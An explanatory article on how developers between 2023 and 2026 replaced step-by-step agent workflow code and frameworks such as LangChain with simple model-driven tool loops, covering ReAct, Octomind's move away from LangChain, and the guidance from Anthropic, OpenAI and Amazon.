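# Replacing agent workflow code with simple model loops: what practitioners report, 2023 to 2026

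## Workflows, model loops and four kinds of replacement

A large language model takes in text and produces text. To use one for a job with several steps, such as repairing a program or compiling a research report, a developer has to write an ordinary program that supplies the input and acts on the output. Some developers set out the steps in code and call the model at chosen points. Others write a short loop in which the model names an action, the program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, until the model requests no further action. Between 2023 and 2026, many developers reported replacing step-by-step code, or the libraries that held it, with a loop. The reports come from a testing company, university researchers and the makers of the leading coding products, among others. Similar words in these reports often describe quite different changes.

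### The parts of an agent

A *model call* is one request to a model and the reply to it. The model keeps no memory from one call to the next. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a programming tutorial, demonstrates this with a chatbot that passes on only the user's latest message. The user types that his shirt is blue, then asks what colour it is, and the chatbot replies that it cannot know. Sending the whole conversation with every call fixes this.

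A model's *context* is everything it receives on a given call, including the developer's instructions, earlier messages, tool descriptions and the results of earlier actions. Each model has a limit, called the context window, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, notes that the window has to hold the reply as well as the input. Developers write little of the text in a long context. *The canonical agent architecture* (Goyal, 2025) reports that in a typical agent conversation, tool results make up 67.6% of the tokens and the developer's standing instructions 3.4%.

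A *tool call* is a model's structured request to run a function. The developer describes some functions to the model, such as one that runs a shell command, and the model can reply with a function's name and arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states explicitly that the model itself executes nothing. The developer's code runs the function and puts the result into the next call to the model.

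The *harness* is all the code around the model, including the loop, the tools, the permissions and the handling of history. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses "harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the code that executes, but notes that many products use "harness" for both. The broad sense is more useful for comparing rewrites, because any test of an agent tests the harness and model together. A *framework* is a third-party library, such as LangChain, that supplies ready-made parts for a harness, though a harness can be built without one.

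Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows from agents by what controls the sequence of steps. In a *workflow*, models and tools run "through predefined code paths", while in an *agent*, models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The simplest workflow is a *chain*, a fixed sequence of steps. A *graph* is a set of steps joined by permitted transitions. LangChain's *LangGraph* (2024) describes transitions that depend on the result of a function, which often calls a model. The difference between workflows and agents is therefore one of degree, because a model that picks a branch in a graph partly controls the order of steps, but can choose only among the branches the developer defined.

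The *model loop* is at the far end, where the model may pick any tool at any time. *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", which amounts to a model loop. Simon Willison, a software developer, settled on this definition after gathering 211 from the public. Some of Anthropic's customers use the word more broadly and call their workflows agents too.

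### One repair written two ways

Suppose a shop program has a function `total` in `cart.py` that takes a discount off a price. It gets the discount from `discount_rate` in `prices.py`, which returns 10 when it should return 0.10. A test checks that the total for an item priced at 100 is 90. The program computes 100 × (1 − 10), which is −900, so the test fails.

A workflow for repairing failed tests might locate the fault, edit the code, run the test and retry twice:

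```
report = run_test("test_total")
place  = call_model("Name the function at fault.", report, file_names)
for attempt in 1 to 3:                  # one try and two retries
    patch  = call_model("Rewrite this function.", report, read(place))
    apply(patch)
    report = run_test("test_total")
    if report.passed:
        stop("repaired")
stop("not repaired")
```

The developer chose the order of the steps before the fault existed. The model makes at most four replies, one to name a function and up to three to rewrite it, and each time it sees only what the code has assembled for that step. The second line is the weak point because the test calls `total` directly, so the model may well name `total`, and no later step lets it look at `prices.py`. All three attempts then go to the wrong function. The best patch it can write makes `total` divide the rate by 100, which passes the test but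 leaves the bad rate in place for every other function that uses it. A developer who noticed this could add a second locating step, or a branch for faults in imported files, and workflows grow as developers make such additions for each difficulty they foresee.

The loop contains no mention of locating or retrying:

```
messages = [instructions, task, file_names]
tools    = {"read": read, "edit": edit, "run_test": run_test}

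for turn in 1 to 30:
    reply = call_model(messages, tools)
    messages.append(reply)
    if reply.tool_calls is empty:
        stop(reply.text)
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        if permitted(call):
            result = tools[call.name](call.arguments)
        else:
            result = "Permission refused."
        messages.append(result)
stop("turn limit reached")
```

A successful run could go as follows. The list starts with three items: the instructions, the task and the names of the files.

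| Turn | Model's request | Message list after the turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the test | The three opening items, the request, and the report "expected 90, got −900" (5 items) |
| 2 | Read `cart.py` and `prices.py` | All of the above, the request, and the text of each file (8 items) |
| 3 | Change 10 to 0.10 in `prices.py`, then run the test | All of the above, the request, confirmation of the edit, and a passing report (11 items) |

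On the fourth call the model returns only text, and the loop ends. The model chose each step after receiving the result of the previous one, and it could open the second file because the code did not prevent it. The developer still decided which tools exist, which calls to permit, and when to abandon a run.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, which documents the loop in the coding product Claude Code, describes a very similar session. The model runs a project's tests and sees three failures, reads two files, then edits one and reruns the tests. It finishes with a sentence of text. A cap of two tool-using turns would have ended that session before the edit. When the harness refuses a tool call, the model receives the refusal as the result and typically tries another way or reports that it could not proceed.

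Each call in the loop resends the conversation so far. The four calls in the example send 3, 5, 8 and 11 items, 27 in all, for a conversation that ends with 12. If every turn adds about the same amount, the total sent grows with the square of the number of turns. Bolin acknowledges this for Codex and explains how OpenAI limits the effect. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so the provider can reuse its earlier computation, and the computation needed to run the model then grows only in proportion to the length of the conversation. Once the list passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter one that represents the conversation so far, a step known as compaction. Measures like these are part of the reason real harnesses are far longer than fifteen lines.

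### Origins of the loop, and the case for workflows in 2023

The loop dates from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a model alternates between written thoughts, actions and observations. At step t, the model chooses its next action aₜ from the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which records all observations and actions so far and corresponds to the message list in the example. *ReAct* expands the set of permitted actions to include any piece of language, which it calls a thought. A thought doesn't affect the outside world or produce an observation, but it is added to the context, where later steps can use it.

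Yao and colleagues tried the pattern on Google's PaLM-540B, with a few worked examples in the prompt. For questions that needed facts from Wikipedia, the model could search for a page, look up a string in it, or finish with an answer. ReAct scored 60.9% on the fact-checking set Fever, against 56.3% for step-by-step reasoning without tools, but 27.4% against 29.4% on the question set HotpotQA. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, it beat systems trained on many examples by 34 percentage points.

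The team also read a sample of ReAct's failures on HotpotQA and attributed 47% of them to faulty reasoning. That category included a frequent pattern in which the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. *ReAct* capped runs at seven steps on one dataset and five on the other because more steps did not improve results.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed the reason for the gains. It attributes performance on tasks such as ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task, and reports that changes as slight as using synonyms in the examples could harm performance. This criticism challenges the value of interleaved thoughts but does not undermine the loop's control structure. It does suggest that, with the models of that period, the loop relied heavily on hand-written examples.

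ReAct's program had to pick the action out of ordinary text. In June 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 trained to recognise when a function was needed and to reply with arguments in JSON, a standard format for structured data. On the same day, Willison (2023), in *OpenAI*, called this effectively the ReAct pattern, with models fine-tuned to execute it. Developers could therefore have written the fifteen-line loop by mid-2023, but many wrote workflows instead, for reasons that were sound at the time.

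Tool calls from earlier models were unreliable. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reported in August 2024 that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored below 40% on a test of following complex formats, while a new model scored 100% with a feature that enforces the format. Developers had worked around the problem with open-source tools, careful prompts and repeated requests. The test was OpenAI's own and deliberately hard, and Willison (2024) recalled in *OpenAI* that replies had usually been valid in his experience, though never guaranteed to be.

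Context windows were also small. In June 2023, the standard GPT-3.5 accepted about 4,000 tokens, or roughly five pages of text, based on OpenAI's estimate that the new 16,000-token version could hold about 20 pages. Two source files and a test report could fill that. A workflow starts each call with a fresh, short context, whereas a loop includes its whole history in each call.

The third reason was compounding error. *What We Learned from a Year of Building with LLMs (Part I)* (Yan, Bischof and colleagues, 2024), which pooled the experience of six practitioners, advised developers to "prioritize deterministic workflows for now". It argued that each step an agent takes may fail and that the agent's chances of recovery are poor, so the odds of finishing fall exponentially with the number of steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ, which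 at 95% per step is 60% for ten steps and 36% for twenty. This calculation assumes that a failed step stays failed. In a loop, the result of a failed test goes back to the model, which can try something else, so the argument weakens to the extent that the model can correct its failures.

Weak models often need explicit instructions to use their tools correctly. In a tutorial from Educated Guesswork, the loop ran on a small model of about 20 billion parameters with two tools, one to read a room's temperature and one to turn on the heat. When the instructions didn't explicitly tell it to use a tool for the heating, the model read the temperature and then replied that it had no access to real-time data.

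Workflows had also produced measured gains. Yan and colleagues cite AlphaCodium, a workflow in which GPT-4 analyzes a programming problem, drafts and ranks solutions, writes extra tests and revises. It raised the share of CodeContests problems solved within five attempts from 19% to 44%. The baseline was a single prompt, so the result shows that several steps worked better than one, but not how a loop with access to the same tests would have done. LangChain reported in January 2024 that teams putting agents into service often wanted more control than a loop gave them, such as forcing the agent to call a particular tool first or varying the prompt with the stage of the task.

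### Four changes that reports run together

A team that says it has replaced a complicated system with a simple loop may have made up to four separate changes. Suppose the repair program had originally been built on a framework, with a fixed order of steps, a dedicated tool for each operation, and three specialised agents for locating, editing and testing. Its developers could make any one of the following changes without making the others.

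| Change | In the repair program | What can stay as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a framework | Plain functions replace the library's ready-made parts | The order of steps, the tools, the three agents |
| Handing the order of steps to the model | The model decides when to locate, edit or test | The framework, the tools, the three agents, which the model now calls as it sees fit |
| Cutting or generalising the tools | One shell-command tool replaces separate tools for reading, editing and testing | The framework, the order of steps, the three agents |
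| Merging specialised agents | One agent with one message list does all three jobs | The framework, the tools, and even the order, if the code tells that agent to locate, then edit, then test |

Unlike the other changes, **dropping a framework** should not affect the model's success rate if the model receives the same text and has the same options as before. It helps developers instead, because frameworks, as Anthropic observes, can hide the underlying prompts and replies and so make faults harder to trace. Leaving a framework does not imply adopting a loop, since frameworks can contain loops. In LangGraph, a developer can write one as two nodes, "model" and "tools", with a fixed transition from tools back to model and a conditional one from model to either tools or the end. LangChain's older AgentExecutor already ran the same cycle. Developers can also adopt a loop and still rely on a library.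 The one described in Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* runs the loop for them, and Anthropic recommends a hand-written loop only for special needs such as human approval or custom logging.

**Handing over the order of steps** to the model turns a workflow into an agent in Anthropic's sense. The model can then choose to open `prices.py`, but it may also repeat itself, as Yao and colleagues saw. Anthropic warns of higher costs and compounding errors.

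Advice on **tools** conflicts. In an article for Braintrust, which sells software for evaluating AI products, Goyal argues for both the loop and narrow tools. His example replaces a general message-sending function that has many options with one that notifies a customer and takes two arguments. Anthropic publishes standard definitions for a shell tool and a file editor, and trains Claude on thousands of successful runs that use them. It reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. If a system improves after switching to shell commands, the cause may therefore be the model's training rather than other changes in the code. A workflow could also switch to shell commands, by having its editing step return them instead of a rewritten function.

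**Merging agents** changes what information each part of the system has. In the three-agent version, the locating agent might read both files and pass on only the words "`total` in `cart.py`". The editing agent would then work without the evidence that pointed to `prices.py`. A single message list keeps that evidence available but makes the context longer. A system built on a loop can still have several agents. Hugging Face describes sub-agents, each with its own model and instructions, that take a subtask from another agent and return a result. Goyal points out that, for the calling agent, a sub-agent is one more tool call, which starts a second loop.

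## Octomind removes LangChain, 2023 to 2024

Octomind is a software-testing company whose agents write and repair end-to-end tests, which operate a web application through a browser as a user would. It used LangChain in production for more than 12 months from early 2023, then removed it in 2024. The engineer Fabian Both explained the decision in Octomind's post *why we no longer use LangChain for building our AI agents*. The post received 480 points on the programmers' forum Hacker News in June 2024, according to Plushcap's *Octomind Hacker News data*.

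In 2023 LangChain looked like the best choice to Octomind because it was popular and had many ready-made components. Octomind says it helped early on, while the company's needs were simple and matched what the library's designers had expected. As those needs grew, Octomind's developers had to dig into the library's internals to change how their own system behaved. Eventually they were spending as much time understanding and debugging LangChain as building features.

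### One request, with and without the library

Octomind illustrates the problem with a program that translates an English word into Italian. In condensed form, and with a missing line restored that creates the model in the LangChain version, the two ways of writing it are:

```
# With OpenAI's package
client = OpenAI()
reply  = client.chat.completions.create(model, messages)

# With LangChain
model    = ChatOpenAI()
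template = ChatPromptTemplate.from_messages(messages)
parser   = StrOutputParser()
reply    = (template | model | parser).invoke(values)
```

Octomind counts one class and one function call in the first version, and three classes and four calls in the second. The count is slightly unfair, since creating the client is also a call. Octomind objects mainly to the new concepts. A prompt template holds the messages, with blanks for the word and the language, and an output parser extracts the text from the model's reply. The `|` sign, which LangChain redefines, joins the parts into a chain that passes each one's output to the next. A developer has to learn all of this to send a single request, and when something fails, the error report runs through layers of library code the developer didn't write.

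Octomind's example of a good abstraction is `requests`, a Python library for fetching data from the web. It does in two lines what Python's built-in tools do in five, and the code is easier to read.

The translation program is a weak test of LangChain, though, because it sends one request to one provider. Harrison Chase, who wrote the first version of LangChain, describes the freedom to switch between models as one of its main benefits in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain* (2025). Octomind used several models in its product, so it may have benefited from that freedom, but it doesn't weigh this benefit in its post. The program also has no tools and makes only one model call, so it provides no evidence about whether the code or the model should choose the order of steps.

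### Sub-agents and changing tools

Octomind's product uses agents to find things to test, generate the tests and fix them. The company began with a single agent that worked in sequence. When it wanted that agent to start sub-agents and interact with them, or several specialist agents to work together, Octomind found that LangChain was "the limiting factor".

The team also wanted to change an agent's available tools during a run, based on business rules and the model's output. For example, a repair agent might be allowed to edit a test only after it had reproduced the failure. Octomind said LangChain gave outside code no way to observe an agent's state, so the team reduced the feature to what the library allowed.

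Neither feature is hard to add when developers own the loop. In the loop from the shop example, the program sends the list of tools to the model on every call, so one extra line can change it:

```
for turn in 1 to 30:
    tools = choose_tools(messages, business_rules)
    reply = call_model(messages, tools)
    ...
```

Here `choose_tools` is an ordinary function that can read the whole message list. A sub-agent can also be an ordinary function with its own loop. A ready-made agent such as LangChain's AgentExecutor runs the loop inside the library, so a developer can intervene only at the points the library's designers provided.

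### What replaced the library

Octomind replaced LangChain with what it calls "modular building blocks with minimal abstractions", meaning plain code and a few outside packages that each do a well-understood job and are easy to swap. The company says most applications need four components: a client for calling models, functions for the models to call, a vector database for finding relevant documents, and a platform for recording and evaluating what the system does. It treats most other work, such as managing files and saved state, as ordinary programming. It concedes that a team starting without a framework will take longer to assemble its tools.

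Octomind clearly made only one of the four kinds of replacement, which was dropping a framework. It doesn't report giving a model control over the order of steps. In the post, it expects most teams to write mainly sequential code, and even those that use agents to rarely need more than simple communication between them "in a predetermined sequential flow", which is a workflow. It wasn't merging agents, because it wanted more of them, and its complaint about tools concerned when an agent could use them rather than how many there were.

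In *When an AI agent framework is the wrong answer*, Kothari cites Octomind in support of writing "a model call, a loop, some error handling" in perhaps fifty lines of Python. A reader could easily take this for a model loop, but the same article recommends fixed business processes with one or two AI steps, which is closer to Octomind's own advice. Kothari runs Tallyfy, which sells workflow software.

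Octomind reports that its team became happier and more productive, and could develop "more quickly and with less friction". It gives no figures for development speed. It also doesn't say what share of the generated tests worked before or after the change, so the report is no evidence that the agents themselves got better or worse. Octomind doesn't name the models in its product, although the translation example uses GPT-4o. Faster development is plausible, because the developers no longer had to express each idea in LangChain's terms. But they may also have worked faster because they were rebuilding a system they had run for a year and knew what it needed.

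### Chase's reply and Microsoft's second thoughts

Chase, by then LangChain's chief executive, joined the Hacker News discussion. Kothari quotes him as writing that LangChain's first version "was pretty high level and absolutely abstracted away too much". Chase also agreed that frameworks are useful when there are clear patterns, and pointed readers to LangGraph as a lower-level alternative.

Chase recalls that LangChain had already begun to receive a lot of negative feedback around the summer of 2023. Some of it concerned faults that the company could fix directly, such as hidden prompts, conflicting dependencies and updates that broke existing code. Requests for more control were harder to meet, because the high-level interfaces that made LangChain easy to start with also made it hard to customise. The company began work on LangGraph that summer and launched it in early 2024, promising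 no hidden prompts and full control over both workflows and agents. Octomind published its post a few months later, but the post discusses only LangChain.

In September 2024, engineers from a Microsoft group that builds systems with large customers published a similar criticism, *Earning Agentic (and LangChain) Complexity*. Some of them had strongly advocated LangChain in early 2023, but they wrote that they could no longer give it "an unqualified endorsement". Like Octomind, they found its abstractions hard to adapt, for instance when changing an agent's default prompts or the way it described tools to the model. They added that LangChain was still at version 0.2, that its updates had forced significant rework on many of their projects, and that most of Microsoft's own product teams avoided it because of reported security issues.

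To show how much code the library brought with it, the engineers installed four LangChain packages for a sample chatbot and counted the other packages each one depends on. They got 90 for the main package and 155 for the one with community contributions. These figures are probably too high, because the engineers counted lines in a printed dependency tree, where a shared package can appear several times. A scan of the four packages found no known vulnerabilities.

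The Microsoft engineers' advice on agents runs against the model loop. They had seen agents vary widely in accuracy and speed, though they published no measurements, and some recent customers had avoided agents as too risky for production. They preferred explicit components in a predictable order, such as one that rewrites a user's query and another that generates the answer. A developer can then improve the rewriting step without affecting a model's later choice of tools. They suggested starting with a fixed path and direct calls to the model, then adding an agent or a framework only if it beat that baseline. A team that followed this advice could drop LangChain and have a stricter workflow than before.

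### LangChain rebuilt around a loop

LangChain reached version 1.0 in October 2025. The announcement, *LangChain and LangGraph Agent Frameworks Reach v1.0 Milestones* (Runkle, 2025), acknowledged that the library's abstractions had been "sometimes too heavy" and that developers wanted more control over the agent loop. The new version centres on `create_agent`, a function that takes a model, tools and a prompt and runs them in a loop. The old chains moved to a separate package, `langchain-classic`. LangChain also promised not to break existing code again before version 2.0, which addressed one of the Microsoft engineers' complaints.

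The release also removed a fixed step. Earlier agents made an extra model call after the main loop to put the answer into a required format. Version 1.0 formats the answer inside the loop, which Runkle says reduces delay and cost.

Developers customise the loop through *middleware*, their own code that runs at set points, such as before each model call or around each tool call. An example in LangChain's documentation checks the user's expertise at each model call and gives experts a more powerful model with advanced search and data analysis. Other users get a weaker model with simple search and a calculator. Octomind had wanted this kind of control over tools, and LangChain 1.0 offered it about 16 months after the post reached Hacker News.

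LangChain also offers Deep Agents, a library that supports sub-agents. Its `task` tool hands work to a sub-agent, which starts with a clean context and returns only its result (Baeke, 2026, *Deep Agents from zero*). That allows delegation, but Octomind had also wanted sub-agents to interact with the agent that started them. In 2026, LangChain announced that an early release of version 0.5 added asynchronous sub-agents, so a main agent doesn't have to wait for each one to finish.

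Deep Agents also supplies file storage, planning and summaries of long conversations. Baeke builds most of his agents with it and argues that a bare loop "falls apart on longer work" because the agent loses track of its task and its context fills with tool output. According to the package's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, its main inspiration was Claude Code. Each agent the library creates runs as a LangGraph graph.

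LangChain still recommends explicit graphs for some jobs. Runkle suggests LangGraph for processes that mix fixed and model-directed steps, for sensitive work that needs human oversight, and for applications with tight limits on cost or delay. By July 2026, Runkle and Chase (2026) were calling both loops and graphs "implementation details" in *3 Years of Graph Engineering with LangGraph*. LangChain benefits if developers keep using its libraries, whichever design they choose, and Chase announced version 1.0 together with a $125 million funding round. The company's admissions about its early library went against that interest, so they are more credible than its assurance that the new version solved the problems.

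### Ronacher's case for writing your own

A month after LangChain 1.0, the software developer Armin Ronacher argued in *Agent Design Is Still Hard* (2025) that agent libraries were still not worth adopting. His team already ran its own loop and used only the part of the Vercel AI SDK library that gives different companies' models a common interface. He wrote that they would not make even that choice again. He now preferred to build his own abstraction on top of the model companies' packages. The model would still decide the order of steps.

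One reason was that models differ too much for a common interface to suit them all. They need different tool instructions and different amounts of reminding, and their providers handle caching (the reuse of earlier computation) differently. Another reason was trouble with tools that run on a provider's servers. He said that using Anthropic's web search through the Vercel library "routinely destroys the message history", and his team hadn't fully worked out why. Damage to the history changes the text the model receives, so removing the library could make the agent better at its task.

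Caching also complicates Octomind's wish to change tools during a run. Anthropic has developers mark the points up to which it should save its computation. Ronacher puts one mark after the standing instructions and two in the conversation, and moves the last one forward as the conversation grows. The savings depend on keeping the instructions and the set of tools mostly unchanged, so his program puts even the current time in a later message. If an agent's tools changed often, it would keep losing its saved computation, and the developer would pay to process the conversation again. Middleware makes tool changes easy to write but doesn't remove this cost.

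Ronacher's loop still contains rules written by developers. After a tool call, his program may remind the model of its overall goal, suggest how to retry a failed action, or report something that has changed in the background. The agent communicates with people through a tool that sends email, and sometimes finishes without using it. When that happens, the program adds a message encouraging the model to use the tool.

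For the main loop he preferred Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet models, which he considered the best at calling tools. He did not compare results with and without the library. He described testing as the hardest problem in building agents and said his team had not found a satisfactory solution. He thought his advice might change once agent designs settled down. Baeke's tutorial, which recommends Deep Agents as a starting point, appeared about eleven months later.

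## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon advised developers

Ronacher's preference for building directly on the model companies' packages matched advice that Anthropic had published a year earlier. In *Building effective agents* (December 2024), Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang reported that, of the dozens of teams Anthropic had worked with, the most successful used "simple, composable patterns" rather than complex frameworks. They suggested starting with direct calls to a model, since many of the patterns take only a few lines of code. Most of the patterns they recommended are workflows, not model loops.

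### Anthropic's five patterns

Schluntz and Zhang's main rule was to use the simplest design that works and to add complexity only when it demonstrably improves results. They wrote that one model call is enough for many applications if the prompt includes relevant documents and some worked examples. For applications that need more, they described five workflow patterns.

| Pattern | How it works | One of Anthropic's examples |
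|---|---|---|
| Prompt chaining | Each call works on the previous call's output, and code can check the result in between | Write marketing copy, then translate it |
| Routing | A first step classifies the input, and code sends it to a specialised prompt | Separate refund requests from technical questions |
| Parallelization | Several calls work at once, on parts of a task or on the same task, and code combines the results | Several prompts review the same code for security flaws |
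| Orchestrator-workers | One model divides up the task, other calls do the parts, and the first combines them | Make a change that affects many files |
| Evaluator-optimizer | One call writes a draft and another criticises it, over several rounds | Translate a literary work |

These patterns give the model different amounts of control. In a chain, the code fixes the order of steps. In orchestrator-workers, the model chooses the subtasks, which the developer can't know in advance, but the code still requires it to divide the task first and combine the results last.

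Anthropic argues that fixed structure can improve results as well as make them predictable. A chain of model calls takes longer than a single call but makes each call easier, which should raise accuracy. It also reports that screening users' requests in a separate call tends to work better than having one call both screen and answer them.

It recommends agents for open-ended problems where the developer can't predict the number of steps or write down a fixed path, and has some trust in the model's decisions. Its two main examples are customer support and coding, which both have clear measures of success. Translating a product description doesn't need an agent, but repairing the failed test in the shop program fits the recommendation, because the developer can't know beforehand which files the fault involves and the test shows whether a repair worked.

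Of the four kinds of replacement, Anthropic argued only for dropping a framework, and it still accepted frameworks as a way to get started if developers understood the underlying code. It credited workflows with "predictability and consistency for well-defined tasks". Its description of agents as typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop" is about how easy they are to write, though it may have encouraged some readers to think Anthropic was advising them to replace workflows with agents. Anthropic separately discusses when to use agents.

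The post contains little evidence that outsiders can check. Anthropic gives no success rates for the dozens of teams and doesn't compare a workflow with a loop on the same task. The post's most specific finding concerns the tools for an agent that Anthropic's engineers built for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems from GitHub. They spent more time improving these tools than the overall prompt. The model made mistakes with relative file paths after it moved out of the project's main folder. The engineers changed the tool to require full paths, and the mistakes stopped.

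Anthropic charges for model use by the token, so it earns more from an agent that takes thirty turns than from a single call. Its advice to try the single call first therefore works against its revenue, at least in the short run. It has more to gain from its advice about frameworks, because libraries such as LangChain make it easier to switch to a competitor's model. Anthropic has kept teaching workflows since, and says its later e-book, *Building Effective AI Agents*, gives guidance on choosing between single-agent, multi-agent and workflow designs.

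### OpenAI's guide and its Agents SDK

In April 2025, OpenAI published *A practical guide to building agents*, which draws on its customers' deployments. The guide uses "workflow" differently from Anthropic, to mean the sequence of steps needed to reach a user's goal, whether code or a model chooses those steps. An agent that "executes a workflow" in OpenAI's terms can therefore be a plain model loop.

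OpenAI recommends agents for difficult judgements, such as approving refunds, for work governed by rules that have become too intricate to maintain, and for tasks that depend on interpreting ordinary language, such as processing an insurance claim. Otherwise, it says, "a deterministic solution may suffice". It calls the loop central to how an agent works. Its Agents SDK, a library released in March 2025, calls the model repeatedly until the model produces a final output of a specified type or, as in the shop example, replies without a tool call.

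OpenAI also advises developers to turn existing procedures, such as customer-support scripts, into numbered instructions for the model. Each step should specify an action, and conditional steps should cover cases such as missing information. For example, a developer might instruct a support agent to ask for the order number, look up the order and then check the refund policy. A workflow would hold the same sequence in code. Moving it into the prompt lets the model adapt when a customer asks something unexpected, but the model can also skip a step. OpenAI therefore recommends checks outside the model, such as rating each tool's risk by whether its effects are reversible and how much money is involved, and having the program pause before a risky call.

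The guide's criticism of graphs is narrower than it may first appear. OpenAI contrasts frameworks in which developers declare every branch and loop in advance, as a graph, with its own "code-first" approach. It grants that graphs are easy to visualise, but finds that they become cumbersome as the work gets more dynamic and often require developers to learn a specialised language. The shop's repair workflow could be written either way:

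```
# As a graph declared in advance
graph.node("locate", locate)
graph.node("edit", edit)
graph.node("test", run_test)
graph.edge("locate", "edit")
graph.edge("edit", "test")
graph.branch("test", if_failed="edit", if_passed="end")

# As ordinary code
place = locate(report)
while not report.passed:
    edit(place)
    report = run_test()
```

The second version is shorter and uses only constructs every programmer knows. But the developer has fixed the order of steps in both, so code that replaces a declared graph can still be a workflow. OpenAI's documentation for the SDK treats how the control flow is written separately from whether the developer or the model decides it. *Agent orchestration* says developers can let a model decide which agents run, decide it in code, or mix the two, and that each option has its own trade-offs.

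OpenAI advises developers to get as much as possible out of one agent before adding more. It says a split may help when a prompt full of if-then branches has become hard to extend, or when the model keeps choosing the wrong tool. Tool choice errors depend more on how similar the tools are than on how many there are. According to OpenAI, some systems manage more than 15 distinct tools, while others struggle with fewer than 10 that overlap. It recommends trying clearer tool names and descriptions before dividing the agent.

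OpenAI describes two arrangements for developers who do divide the work among agents. A manager agent can call specialists as tools and keep control of the conversation, or one agent can hand the conversation over to another. In OpenAI's handoff example, a triage agent receives a question about a delivery and passes it to an agent that can look up orders. A handoff does the same job as Anthropic's routing pattern, except that the model makes the transfer itself with a tool call. The SDK also passes on the conversation state, so the second agent, unlike the editing agent in the shop example, doesn't have to rely on a short summary.

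In its current developer course, *Building agents*, OpenAI recommends the SDK to people who want to start quickly or connect several agents. It recommends direct use of the Responses API, its interface for calling models, to those who want more control and want to understand what is happening underneath. OpenAI acknowledges that the SDK may make detailed control harder. Anthropic advises most developers to start with direct API calls.

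OpenAI supports this advice with code samples and summaries of customers' experience rather than measurements. It gives the SDK away and charges for model calls. The SDK also works with other companies' models, but OpenAI promotes it together with its own evaluation and fine-tuning products.

### The rise and closure of Agent Builder

In *Introducing AgentKit* (2025), OpenAI announced the release of Agent Builder, a visual canvas on which developers drew a workflow as a graph of connected boxes. Six months earlier, OpenAI had called declared graphs cumbersome. In the customer-service example, the workflow first checks a message for attempts to get around the model's rules. A classification agent then sorts the message, and an if/else box sends it to an agent for returns, customer retention or general information. The workflow ends with a check for invented facts.

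OpenAI's customers reported that Agent Builder saved them a lot of development time. Ramp, a finance-software company, said it had reduced months of complex orchestration and custom code to a couple of hours. Ramp also said that each round of revisions took 70% less time, and that an agent had gone live in two sprints (short development periods) instead of two quarters. The Japanese internet company LY said it had built and run its first multi-agent workflow in under two hours. Ramp valued Agent Builder's canvas partly because legal, product and engineering staff could all follow it, which is harder with a prompt and a loop.

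On 3 June 2026, OpenAI added a notice that it was winding down Agent Builder and would withdraw it on 30 November. It directed customers to the Agents SDK for "workflows that should continue as code", and to Workspace Agents in ChatGPT for jobs better described in ordinary language. OpenAI gave no reason in the notice, and the closure does not show that it had decided against workflow graphs. On the same day it also withdrew Evals, a product for testing models that had nothing to do with whether code or a model chooses the order of steps. OpenAI also clearly expected some customers to keep their workflows without the canvas.

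### Amazon's account of Strands

Amazon made a much stronger claim than Anthropic or OpenAI. In May 2025, Clare Liguori, a senior principal software engineer at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, wrote that better models had made the orchestration code of Amazon's own teams unnecessary. Her post launched Strands Agents, a free library. A developer gives Strands a model, a prompt and a list of tools, and the library runs the loop.

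Liguori's team works on Amazon Q Developer, a programming assistant, and began building agents in early 2023. She recalled that models were then trained mainly for conversation, and that even getting valid JSON from them reliably was a challenge. The team relied on complex frameworks to supply tool instructions, interpret the replies and control the order of steps. As models learned to reason and call tools, some of those frameworks "started to get in our way". With Strands, the time needed to take a new agent from prototype to production fell from months to "days and weeks".

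Her colleague Arron Bailiss gave more detail that September in AWS's *Strands Agents and the Model-Driven Approach*. Q Developer had used separate classifiers to route questions and block unsuitable ones, and blocked users received a fixed reply such as "I'm sorry, I can't answer that question". Amazon kept the check and removed only the code that wrote the reply. The model now received the result of the check as context, so it could explain the refusal or suggest something else. Bailiss also reported faster development, but in his account the time fell from months to weeks.

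Neither engineer reports how many agents the figures cover or how often the agents succeeded before and after. Models, library and staff all changed over the period, and by 2025 the team had two years' more practice. Ramp also reported that development time fell from months to hours, but it credited a graph builder. A short development time is therefore weak evidence that a loop is the better design. Liguori's more interesting claim is that the old code made up for things models couldn't yet do, which fits the unreliable tool calls that OpenAI documented in 2024.

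Bailiss's post contradicts his claim that the new approach "eliminates this brittleness entirely". He recommends graphs for processes with mandatory checkpoints, and reports that AWS teams use them for data pipelines and for compliance work that needs an audit trail. But he says that if a graph runs from research to analysis to a report, the analysis agent can't ask for more research when it finds a gap. He advises continuous testing for agents that choose their own steps, because they don't behave the same way every time.

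From the start, Strands included workflow and graph tools that the model could choose to use. When version 1.0 came out in July 2025, Amazon announced it under the headline "Production-Ready Multi-Agent Orchestration", as listed by AWS News Feed (2025). Strands users also have to add their own code where models fall short. Liguori mentions an internal agent with more than 6,000 tools, far too many for a model to choose from accurately. A search step finds the tools relevant to the task, and the model receives descriptions of only those.

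Strands supports models from many providers but defaults to Amazon Bedrock, a paid service for running models. Its ready-made deployment examples run on Amazon's servers. Amazon therefore gains when developers adopt the library, even though it is free.

### What Anthropic removed from its own harnesses, and what it added

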